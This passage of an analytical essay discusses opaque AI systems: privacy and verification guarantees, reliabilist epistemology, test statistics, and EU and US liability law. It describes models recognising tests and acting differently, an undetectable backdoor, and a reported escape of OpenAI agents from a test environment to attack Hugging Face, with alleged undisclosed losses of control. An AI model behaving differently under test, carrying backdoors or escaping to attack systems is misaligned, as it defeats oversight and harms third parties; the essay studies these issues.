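Knowing a curve's origin does not prove that it is strong. In October Valsorda wrote that he would now recommend the NIST curves over their main rival. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and "have always existed", but the companies did not name an algorithm. *Anthropic, OpenAI confirm weaknesses in internet crypto* (Ferris, 2026) reports that a source told Schneier that P-256 had been broken, though Schneier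 did not know the details and warned that cryptographers use "broken" in several senses. Whichever algorithms are affected, experts had studied the published designs without reporting these weaknesses.

### When inspection is not enough

Because reading a system may not reveal every fault, security engineers rely partly on designs whose guarantees do not depend on anyone finding them all. The history of anonymised data illustrates why. Companies and public bodies used to remove the names from a dataset, look it over and publish it. Researchers then identified people in "anonymised" data from AOL, Netflix and medical records by combining it with other sources. This is an example of what Müller calls deep opacity, and inspecting the dataset could not have removed it.

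Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues answered with differential privacy, which is a property of the procedure that handles the data. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of models that it could produce,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

where ε is a small number that the designer chooses. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including a past customer's record can make any given result at most about 10.5% more likely. The bank could give her this assurance whatever other data somebody later obtained, and without understanding a single weight. Differential privacy therefore carries over to trained models, at some cost in accuracy. An outsider cannot confirm it from the weights alone, however, and needs evidence that the developer really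 followed the procedure.

Other guarantees are visible in the weights. Suppose the bank wants a network in which a higher income can never raise an applicant's risk score. If f never decreases, the bank can guarantee this by making every weight on income in the first layer zero or negative, and every weight in the later layers zero or positive. More income can then only lower the first layer's outputs or leave them unchanged, and the later layers preserve the direction of that change. An inspector could check the rule by reading the signs of the weights. But the rule restricts what the network can learn and leaves the rest of its behaviour as obscure as before.

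Formal proof can also cover properties that are less visibly built into a program. A programmer states a property in mathematical terms, and a computer checks a proof that the program has it for every possible input. A proof that OpenSSL never read beyond the end of a message would have ruled out Heartbleed. Valsorda mentions formally verified code for elliptic curve arithmetic. Verification shows that the code calculates correctly, but not that the curve is hard to break.

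Similar proofs are possible for neural networks. Suppose one unit computes

y = max(0, 0.6x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0.1)

and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The sum inside the brackets is smallest at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, where it is −0.1, and largest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where it is 0.7. The output therefore always lies between 0 and 0.7. A computer can carry such ranges from layer to layer and may be able to prove, for instance, that no change of address alone moves the applicant's score by more than 0.05.

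The ranges tend to become too wide to be useful. If a later unit subtracts y from an exact copy of y, the result is always 0, but a method that uses only the two ranges gives a result between −0.7 and 0.7. More exact methods avoid this but can take impossibly long on large networks. Someone also has to state the property mathematically, which is easy for "the score changes by at most 0.05", but "the model treats immigrants fairly" has no agreed mathematical form. Formal proof therefore carries over to trained models mainly for small networks and narrow properties.

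Some flaws will get through all of this, so security researchers have worked out how to report them. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the people who can repair the system and publishes after they have had time to fix it. Anthropic had a security firm, Calif, report the jsrsasign flaw to the library's maintainer. Hall and colleagues note that most of the field regards eventual publication as part of the process, because everyone affected needs to know and other designers can learn from the mistake.

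The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December have so far gone through only the private stage of disclosure. The two companies told the American government, restricted access to the findings, and said they were not publishing their methods, so outsiders have had to compare official statements. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two, both dated 2 December. In one, three federal bodies including the National Security Agency found no immediate and widespread threat, while in the other, the agency's own notice, it described "a significant threat". Withholding the details may well be right while half the internet still uses the affected methods, but it leaves the public unable to judge which description is more accurate.

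AI developers can adopt the reporting part of coordinated disclosure without understanding their models, and some have begun to. Deciding whom to tell is harder than with software. The longer version of *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* asks whether someone who finds that a model repeats private records from its training data should inform the developer, the owner of the data, the people described in it or all of them, since their interests may conflict. Repair is also harder. OpenSSL's developers could fix Heartbleed with a few lines of code because they knew which lines were wrong, but the firm that built the loan model may have no such lines to change. It can retrain the model and test whether the fault is gone, but retraining may also change decisions about other applicants, and the firm may not know why.

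## Whether anyone must understand a system to vouch for it

A bank may buy a loan model solely because it did well in tests, even though the developer cannot explain it. Vouching for a system means telling others they can rely on it, and answering for it if that turns out to be wrong. People usually vouch for things they understand. Asking what makes ordinary reliance on experts reasonable can help show whether people could also vouch for a system that nobody understands.

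A patient with chest pain takes the pills her doctor prescribes without examining the evidence for them, which she might not be able to follow. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that such a person can still be rational, and often more rational than if she tried to work things out herself, as long as she has good reason to think the expert has good reasons. Her confidence in the doctor rests mostly on institutions. A medical board licensed the doctor and can revoke the licence, and other doctors could check the doctor's reasoning if something went wrong.

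A loan applicant similarly depends on the loan officer, who depends on the bank, which depends on the software firm. But if the firm's engineers do not know why the model gave her a score of 0.794, they have nobody else to ask.

### Trusting the engineer instead of the bridge

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that this is a serious problem for research. Scientists work in teams and have to trust one another because they cannot check everything their colleagues do. This trust is more than reliance. Scientists may be disappointed by a faulty thermometer, but they are betrayed by a colleague who fakes data. On this view, scientists strictly speaking trust the people who built their instruments rather than the instruments themselves, much as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers.

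When an AI application is opaque even to its developers, nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how it works, including any value judgments built into it, such as how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing one tumour. Koskinen therefore thinks these applications break the networks of trust that science depends on. Some philosophers would treat a scientist and her instrument as a single agent, provided she would notice if the instrument went wrong. Koskinen replies that a scientist would notice if an image classifier called a seagull a toaster, but would probably miss a subtler mistake.

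Scientists in the past may also have relied on things that nobody understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. They could vouch for its effects but not for its mechanism. Someone at the bank could likewise sign a statement about the loan model's error rate and lose her job if she had faked the tests. She would be taking informed responsibility for the error rate, but not for the claim that 0.794 rests on a sensible pattern. Koskinen's point about value judgments also still holds, because a network may make more mistakes about one group than another without anyone having chosen this.

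Koskinen accepts one exception, which Eamon Duede proposed: an opaque system does no harm if it only suggests a hypothesis that people then test by other means. For example, Valsorda could check Claude's guess about the seeds of the NIST curves without knowing how Claude had arrived at it. The bank has no comparable way to check a refusal.

### Treating a model as an expert

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, is more optimistic. Patients rely on doctors because institutions have verified their expertise, and only secondarily because they think doctors are good people. If transparency is mainly a way of establishing that a system is trustworthy, something else might establish it instead. Ross adapts Hardwig's argument into conditions for using an opaque model where a decision could do real harm:

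- Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale intended.
- No transparent model could practically do it.
- Nobody can explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time available. Unwillingness to spend money on an explanation does not count.

The benefits must also outweigh both the cost of failure and the cost of leaving the task undone.

These conditions would rule out many systems. COMPAS fails them because very simple models predicted reoffending about as well as it did. The loan model probably fails too if a scorecard would do nearly as well.

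Certification is the harder part. Doctors can follow the reasoning of the doctors they examine, but no board of examiners could follow the loan model's. They would have to judge it by its results, and Ross concedes that AI has too short a history for anyone to know which methods of certification work. Ross tentatively suggests measuring a model's experience in epochs, or passes through the training data. This seems a mistake, because even a thousand passes through the same loans would not expose the model to new borrowers in the way that years of practice expose a doctor to new patients.

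Ross also suggests building several models with different designs and different training data, and relying on them when they agree, as a patient might after a second opinion. Suppose three models each wrongly reject 1% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all three will wrongly reject the same person with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. If all three learned the same mistake from the same credit records, it could be as high as one in a hundred. Agreement is therefore only as good as the independence behind it, and lenders often draw on the same few sources of data.

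### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek offer a more general account of how people can rely on a process they cannot follow, called computational reliabilism. It builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine, whose next cup will probably be good too. Under computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, and nobody has to follow its internal steps to meet that condition.

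Goldman did not require anyone to show that the process was reliable. Durán and Formanek do, and they name four sources of evidence:

- Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis compares different models of the same thing. Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one of them following individual people, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak but differed by 5 to 10% on how many people it would reach.
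- The history of a technique's successes and failures helps developers judge whether it will work again.
- Experts can judge whether the assumptions and results are plausible, although this is weak evidence by itself.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to algorithms in general, including machine learning. The evidence now consists of technical performance, connection with established science, and acceptance by the relevant communities after debate and replication. High accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photos to tell convicted or wanted people from everybody else. Given one photo from each group, it would have ranked the two correctly about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had not merely memorised the photos. Durán still denies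 that it was reliable, because nothing connected the facial traits with what researchers know about crime.

That verdict is surely right, but it fits awkwardly with a definition on which a reliable algorithm is one whose outputs are true most of the time. This may be partly because a method can be right most of the time and still be unreliable for the conclusion that matters. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 95% of offenders and 95% of everyone else. In a city of 100,000 people with 1,000 offenders, it flags 950 offenders and 4,950 innocent people. It classifies 95% of the city correctly, yet 84% of the people it flags are innocent.

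A system can also be reliable in one place but not in another. Durán mentions Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, add that reliability depends on who is reading the output. They discuss a robot that maps radiation for the police. The map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, so an officer who does not know this might wrongly conclude that a contaminated laboratory is safe. A better-trained officer would draw a true conclusion from the same map. They also argue that the required rate of true beliefs rises with the stakes. (Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, the published version of the same chapter,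 moves some way towards them by speaking of reliable "algorithmic systems", which include the social setting of the program.)

Few users could assess all this for themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. A certifier would need a description of the system's main parts, how they interact, what problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. Without some knowledge of the system's internal workings, it is hard to know what kinds of error to look for. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, likewise treats opacity about errors as a major challenge for the theory. Computational reliabilism may thus remove the need to follow every step, but some knowledge of the system's internal workings is still necessary.

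Koskinen thinks Durán and Formanek describe scientific practice well but explain only reliance, since they do not say who is responsible. Certifiers would supply part of what is missing, because they can be questioned and can lose their accreditation if they certify carelessly.

### Errors that are rare but serious

In a 2020 talk, Humphreys objected that reliability cannot be just a matter of counting correct results. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates the objection with a face recognition program that has an excellent record of identifying suspects and then picks out an innocent person. One error hardly changes the success rate, but Humphreys thought that people should stop treating the program as a source of knowledge if the error is serious enough.

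A loan model that is 99.9% accurate makes 100 errors in 100,000 applications, and the accuracy rate doesn't show which applications those are. If the errors are scattered at random, most of the people affected can perhaps try another bank. But if they all fall among 200 applicants with foreign qualifications, the model is wrong about half of that group. An analyst might discover this by comparing the group with other applicants, but only after thinking to look at foreign qualifications.

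Durán replies by separating random errors from systematic ones. If the program does not repeat the error when someone runs it again under similar conditions, the error was probably bad luck and is no reason to give up on the program. If it does repeat it, something was wrong with the evidence of reliability:

- The evidence may have held only under certain conditions. A face recognition program tested on uncovered faces may fail when people wear surgical masks. Its users should then suspend their trust until the masks come off or the developers adapt the program.
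- It may have been the wrong kind of evidence, like the accuracy of the network that claimed to recognise criminals. Its users should replace it with better evidence, even if this means giving up their belief in the results.
- Nobody may have considered the relevant question. NarxCare, an American tool that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán recommends wider scrutiny in critical cases, such as having doctors check the patient's history.

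Running the loan model again would not help much, because the same weights and the same application give practically the same score every time. Nearly every error would therefore count as systematic. Sometimes there is no second run. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch because software from Ariane 4 tried to store a number in a format that could not hold anything above 32,767. The software had worked on the older rocket, which flew differently.

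The bigger weakness is that this reply tells people how to revise their trust only after they learn of an error, and some errors are never discovered. The bank never finds out which of the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its loan record could look excellent even if the model rejected thousands of good borrowers.

Humphreys's standard is too strict, however, if a single serious error is always enough to disqualify a system, because doctors would fail it too. Durán gives the example of BenevolentAI, a system that helped researchers identify an arthritis drug, baricitinib, as a treatment for Covid-19. The drug can make patients more vulnerable to other viruses, which is dangerous if their immune systems are weak. That is a reason not to follow the suggestion for those patients, but hardly a reason to dismiss the system. A more sensible rule is that the worse an error would be, the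 rarer it has to be, and somebody has to show that it is rare enough.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose a system fails on each case with probability p, independently of the other cases. The chance that n tests reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and take logarithms:

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

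For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A tester who has seen no failures in n tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a system fails less than once in a million cases, a tester needs about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total.

At one minute per result, a person would need 50,000 hours to check three million results, or about 25 years of full-time work. A bank can tolerate a much higher error rate, but the maker of a radiotherapy machine may not be able to.

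Engineers can often get by with far fewer tests because they know how a machine works. Suppose it can give an overdose only if two separate safety devices both fail. About 3,000 clean tests of each device would limit its failure rate to one in 1,000, and if the devices fail independently, the chance that both fail is at most

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

About 6,000 tests can then replace roughly three million, with slightly less confidence in the result. But the engineers must know that the devices are separate and that no single fault can disable both. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses after its software failed, and Durán notes that it had no backup mechanism to prevent this. With a large neural network, engineers usually cannot identify separate parts to test this way, so they have to test the whole system.

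### When the tests no longer match the use

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests come from the conditions in which people will use the system. Suppose three million clean tests are followed by a change in the world, so that one case in every 1,000 is now of a new kind, and the system fails on a tenth of these. The overall failure rate is then at least

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

which is a hundred times the rate that the tests seemed to rule out. A recession could do this to the loan model. Retraining causes a similar problem, because strictly speaking the tests were of a different model. The old results still count if somebody can show that nothing important has changed, but this is hard to show when nobody knows how either version works.

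The rule also fails if the system behaves differently when someone is testing it. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would only have produced more good results, and researchers found the difference by measuring the exhaust while the cars were being driven on the road.

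Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to do this, but a trained model can also pick up cues that distinguish tests from real use, such as invented names or a question that reads like an exam. Snoogle's backdoor, which ordinary tests miss, is a related case. Testers can try to make their cases indistinguishable from real ones, or they can check a sample of real decisions, though errors may then harm people before testers find them. They could also look inside the model for whatever recognises the test, but that would require some of the understanding that computational reliabilism was supposed to make unnecessary.

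### People are opaque too

In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that many proposed rules would hold automated decisions to a higher standard of transparency than human decision-makers could meet. A loan officer who refuses an application because "something felt wrong" cannot explain what happened in her brain. According to Ross, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh accept that this is a double standard but defend it.

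Zerilli and colleagues have a good case against demanding a complete account of a model's internal steps. But the officer's manager usually wants her reasons, and can judge whether they are good ones even if they are not what originally moved her. Koskinen makes a similar point about science, where researchers' thinking is partly opaque even to themselves but their claims need a justification that others can examine. The only justification available for an opaque model's output may be an approximate reconstruction of what the model did. This reply is stronger for science than for lending, because many institutions accept a person's unexplained judgement.

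An officer may also be fired if she lies or discriminates, and knowing this may make her more careful. Withdrawing a bad model protects later applicants, but the threat of withdrawal can't deter the model itself, so it has to deter the people who built or chose the model.

People also have long experience of how other people go wrong. Officers get tired and have prejudices, but one who has read forms correctly all morning is unlikely to mistake a blank page for an excellent application. Models can fail in stranger ways. Koskinen describes an experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, colourful patch that made image classifiers report a toaster almost regardless of what else was in the picture. Good results on ordinary pictures are therefore weaker evidence of how a classifier will handle slightly unusual ones than they would be for a person. This justifies testing models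 more heavily than people, especially because a fault in the bank's model affects applicants at every branch, while a prejudiced officer affects only her own customers.

The model is in one respect easier to test than the officer. If the bank kept resubmitting one application with only the address changed, the model would score each version as usual, but an officer would soon notice and might then judge more fairly than usual.

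## Liability: proving fault, defect and cause

Good test results may justify using a model that nobody understands, but some of the people it affects can still come to harm. Those who seek compensation usually have to prove something about what went wrong. The kind of liability determines whether they have to look inside the model to do so.

### Blame and compensation

*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* separates blame from compensation. Blame depends on what particular people knew, could have found out and could have done about it. Compensation can depend on much less. In many countries an employer must pay when an employee carelessly injures someone while working, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A person hit by a company's driver has to find out who employed the driver, but not how carefully the company hired him. Conversely, an engineer who skips a safety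 test deserves blame even if, by luck, nobody gets hurt and there is nothing to compensate.

Absolute opacity gives some support to the excuse that nobody could have known, but a company that knows it does not understand its model can still decide not to use it where a mistake could kill someone. The company may owe compensation whether or not the excuse is valid.

Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, describe three legal routes to compensation for harm from products.

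| Kind of liability | What the claimant must prove, besides the harm | What she may need to know about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Someone took less care than they should have, and this caused the harm | What the developer knew and did, and sometimes how the system failed |
| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | How safely the system behaves, and sometimes why it failed |
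| Strict liability | A risk for which the defendant answers led to the harm | Usually nothing about its inside |

Lawyers often call product liability strict as well, because the claimant does not have to prove fault. Here "strict liability" means only liability without proof of either fault or defect.

### Fault

To prove fault, a claimant has to show that a reasonable developer would have taken some precaution and that this one did not. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

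B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose the maker of a household robot could have run another month of tests for €50,000, and that this would have cut the chance of a €4 million injury from 3% to 1%. The tests were worth 0.02 × €4,000,000 = €80,000, so it was careless to skip them.

This calculation does not require reading the robot's weights. Estimates of P come from trial runs, complaints and earlier accidents, and the company's emails and test reports may show how it responded to this evidence. The claimant cannot see these documents, but a court can order the company to hand them over. Absolute opacity becomes an obstacle when nobody can estimate P, because the company can then argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

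That argument has limits, since courts do not generally require a defendant to have foreseen exactly how an accident would happen. In 1958 Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. In 1963 the House of Lords ruled that it was enough that a lamp could foreseeably burn a child, even though hardly anyone would have expected an explosion. Similarly, a developer could foresee that a badly contained model might break into other people's computers, even if it could not predict which ones or how.

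California makes a similar argument against OpenAI. In July 2026 hundreds of the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state sued on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state alleges that the company deliberately left out safeguards that its public models have, and that in the weeks before the attack it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

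The complaint also describes the models as unpredictable. This is consistent with its other claims, because unpredictable behavior is a good reason to check the safeguards. California's argument does not depend on why the agents attacked, a question that outside investigators examined in August.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If so, the company knew about the other incidents but they were opaque to the public. No court has ruled on the allegations yet. The state is suing under its unfair business practices and public nuisance laws, so it could win without a court deciding what OpenAI owes Hugging Face. It seeks court orders, the surrender of improper gains, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each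 defendant.

### Defect

A claimant who relies on product liability has to show that the product was unsafe, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. Under the new directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

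The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly counts software as a product. Its preamble makes clear that this includes AI systems and software used over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour does harm, even if its engineers cannot explain it.

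Suppose a household robot knocks a woman down the stairs and she breaks her wrist. She has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. She may still have the robot, but the manufacturer has the design records, test results and training data.

Article 9 of the directive gives her a way to get them. Once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. A trade secret does not automatically block disclosure, because the judge can restrict who sees the documents or attends the hearing. Eric Loomis, by contrast, had to challenge his COMPAS score without its formula. The judge can also require the manufacturer to present complex evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents from existing information.

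Disclosure therefore deals with relative opacity. It lets the claimant's experts see what the manufacturer's experts see, but it cannot give them an explanation that the manufacturer doesn't have either. For that situation the directive has presumptions, which tell a court to treat something as proven unless the other side disproves it. Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if

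- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use, as when a glass bottle explodes.

A manufacturer that leaves out logging equipment the law requires breaks a safety rule, so it cannot benefit from the absence of records it should have kept.

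Another presumption matters more for neural networks. If the claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" after disclosure, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, she only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of her injury. The court must then presume the defect or the causal link. The preamble gives the example of a claim involving an AI system, where the claimant does not have to explain the system's inner workings or what makes them hard to explain.

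Suppose that a court normally needs to be about 90% sure and that the injured woman's experts can make it 70% sure. (The directive has no percentages, and national laws rarely do.) She would ordinarily lose, but with the presumption she wins unless the manufacturer can show that the robot was safe or that something else made her fall. The manufacturer might use test results or a recording, but it can't explain the robot's network if nobody understands it. The robot is still opaque, but the company that chose to sell it, rather than the injured woman, now risks losing the case because of that.

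Disclosure and presumptions do not correspond exactly to relative and absolute opacity. The presumption against a manufacturer that withholds evidence is meant to enforce disclosure. A claimant may also face excessive difficulties with a system that the manufacturer's engineers understand well. The manufacturer then has a reason to explain the system, because doing so can rebut the presumption.

Absolute opacity can also help the manufacturer. Under Article 11, the manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a company's own ignorance is no defence. Proving that nobody could explain the defect should not be enough either. If ordinary trials would have revealed that the robot fails to notice people on stairs, the defect was discoverable, even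 if no expert could say which weights caused it.

Snoogle's undetectable backdoors would be a harder case. A robot maker that had unknowingly installed a network with such a backdoor could cite a mathematical proof that no practical test of the network would have found it. A court might reply that Snoogle itself knew about the backdoor. Member states can restrict the defence that a defect could not have been discovered. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

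### When the new rules start

The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, which would have left products released that day under neither the old law nor the new one, so the EU corrected it in May. AI systems already on the market stay under the 1985 law, which left it uncertain whether software was a product. A substantial update can bring such a system under the new rules.

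Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, injured people generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

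The national laws may also differ on absolute opacity. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to get. The directive does not expressly allow this, so the courts may have to decide whether countries can do it.

### Cause

A claimant must also show that the fault or defect caused her injury. The usual test is whether she would have been harmed without it. Experts can sometimes answer this without understanding the model. Suppose the bank that refused the loan applicant had her old address. If it still has a copy of the model, an engineer can correct the address and run the application again. If the score drops from 0.794 to below the cut-off, the wrong address caused the refusal, even if nobody knows why the model gives the address so much weight.

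Statistics can help too. Suppose that robots of one model injure 3 people a year in every 10,000 homes after a software update, and that the figure was 1 before. If nothing else changed, about one of the three injuries would have happened anyway. The probability that the update caused a particular injury is then

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁ = (3 − 1) / 3 ≈ 67%

where r₁ is the injury rate after the update and r₀ the rate before it. In ordinary civil cases, English and American courts accept a fact that is more likely than not, so 67% could be enough, although judges are wary of statistics without evidence about the particular accident. Courts in countries that demand a higher degree of certainty might still say no. For them the directive's presumption could make the difference, because the claimant would then have to show only a likely cause.

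Tracing harm back to a flaw in training is much harder. To show that biased data led to a refusal, an expert might have to train a new model on better data, and the new model could differ from the old one for unrelated reasons, such as different random starting weights. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that experts would struggle to prove fault or defect even if a cooperative defendant gave them documentation, training data and logs. They also note that many companies contribute to one product, and any of them might be responsible.

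The directive deals with part of this problem without requiring anyone to find the cause. If the robot's camera software came from another firm and was defective, the injured woman can claim the full amount from either company, and the companies can dispute between themselves who should bear it. Courts must also presume that a defect caused the damage when the defect is established and the damage is of a kind it typically causes.

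### Harms that the directive leaves out

The refused applicant cannot use any of these rules. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data. Financial loss or discrimination alone does not create liability under it, even if a defective loan model costs her thousands of euros. She would have to bring a claim under other law, such as discrimination law or a national rule on fault.

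The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. A paper from the Council of the EU explained that people harmed by a complex and opaque system may struggle to work out who is responsible and may be unable to afford to gather the proof. The proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Once a claimant had shown fault, a court could also have presumed that the fault led to the system's output. Both measures might have helped the applicant, as long as national law allowed compensation for her kind of loss.

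The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026 the European Parliament argued about reviving it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But rules for developers do not by themselves compensate anyone the developers harm, and much of the Act is not yet in force.

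The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development as well, which would close another gap. The Product Liability Directive compensates only natural persons and exempts manufacturers that have neither placed a product on the market nor put it into service, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it to claim for an attack by someone else's experimental agents.

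### Two disputes about cars

Two American cases show how much proving liability depends on what each side's experts can see. In April 2019 a Tesla using the driver-assistance system Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the parked car, and seriously injured her companion, Dillon Angulo. The driver had bent down to look for his phone.

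Tesla said it could not find the car's detailed record of the crash. A specialist working for the claimants then recovered data from the Autopilot computer showing that the car had sent the record to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. Tesla found the record there and denied having hidden it deliberately. Until then, the crash had been highly opaque to the claimants because they lacked access to the record, not because of machine learning.

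Experts on both sides could now argue from the same record. The claimants said that the car had detected obstacles ahead but had not braked, and that Tesla should not have let Autopilot operate on such a road. Tesla replied that the driver had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* did not need an explanation of Autopilot's neural networks to assign responsibility or set damages. In August 2025 it put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on the driver. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

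In the Toyota cases, experts could read the software and still disagreed. Toyota recalled millions of cars from 2009 onwards after reports that some had accelerated by themselves. The company blamed floor mats and sticking pedals, but many drivers suspected the software that controlled the throttle. The American road safety regulator asked NASA to investigate. NASA's engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of code and reported in February 2011 that they had found no electronic cause of dangerous acceleration. They cautioned that this did not prove that an electronic cause was impossible.

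Lawyers for injured drivers got another team access to the code. The team, which included the software engineer Michael Barr, studied it in a guarded room for about 18 months. In 2013 Barr told a jury in Oklahoma that a single wrong bit in the computer's memory could stop an important part of the program and leave the throttle open, and that the backup mechanisms would not reliably catch this. Toyota had claimed that the program used 41% of one region of working memory, but Barr put the figure at about 94%, which left much less room for error. The jury found Toyota liable for a crash that had killed one woman and injured another, and awarded $3 million. The parties settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

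The two teams had much of the same code, but their time, information and tasks differed. NASA was looking for a fault that explained the reported incidents, while Barr had to persuade a jury that a fault had probably caused one of them. Neither could establish for certain what had happened in that particular car, because a failure of this kind would have left no record. The crash may therefore have been absolutely opaque, even though the program's design was only relatively opaque.

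American judges sometimes reached a similar result without a rule like Article 10. In another Toyota case in 2013, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a claim even though the claimant's experts could not identify the exact software error or reproduce the acceleration. The judge thought a jury could infer a defect from the circumstances. People had written the software in that case, but courts can probably allow the same inference for model weights that nobody can read.

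### Strict liability

Strict liability removes the need to look inside a system, but claimants must still show that the system caused the harm. Under strict liability, the Toyota claimants would not have needed Barr's 18-month review of the software. They would still have had to prove that the car accelerated by itself and that the driver had not pressed the wrong pedal, which was also in dispute.

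Some members of Congress want to move in this direction for AI. Their discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft seems meant to cover cases like the attack on Hugging Face, and it would matter little that the model's developer did not intend the attack. Whether the rule amounts to strict liability depends on whether a developer could still defend itself by proving that it had taken reasonable care.

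The case for strict liability is strongest where a system is absolutely opaque, because the victim cannot prove fault or defect, and the developer chose to run the risk and profits from it. Having to pay for every injury also gives the developer a reason to look for the cause. If it paid only for proven faults, it might prefer that nobody found the cause.

Against this, a judgment that merely tells a company to pay does not tell it what to fix. How serious this is depends on how often accidents happen. Suppose a robot causes ten injuries a year at €1 million each. There are 20 possible causes, only one of them is the real one, and each costs €2 million to repair. If the company tries the repairs in random order and can see at once whether each has worked, it will need on average

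(20 + 1) / 2 = 10.5

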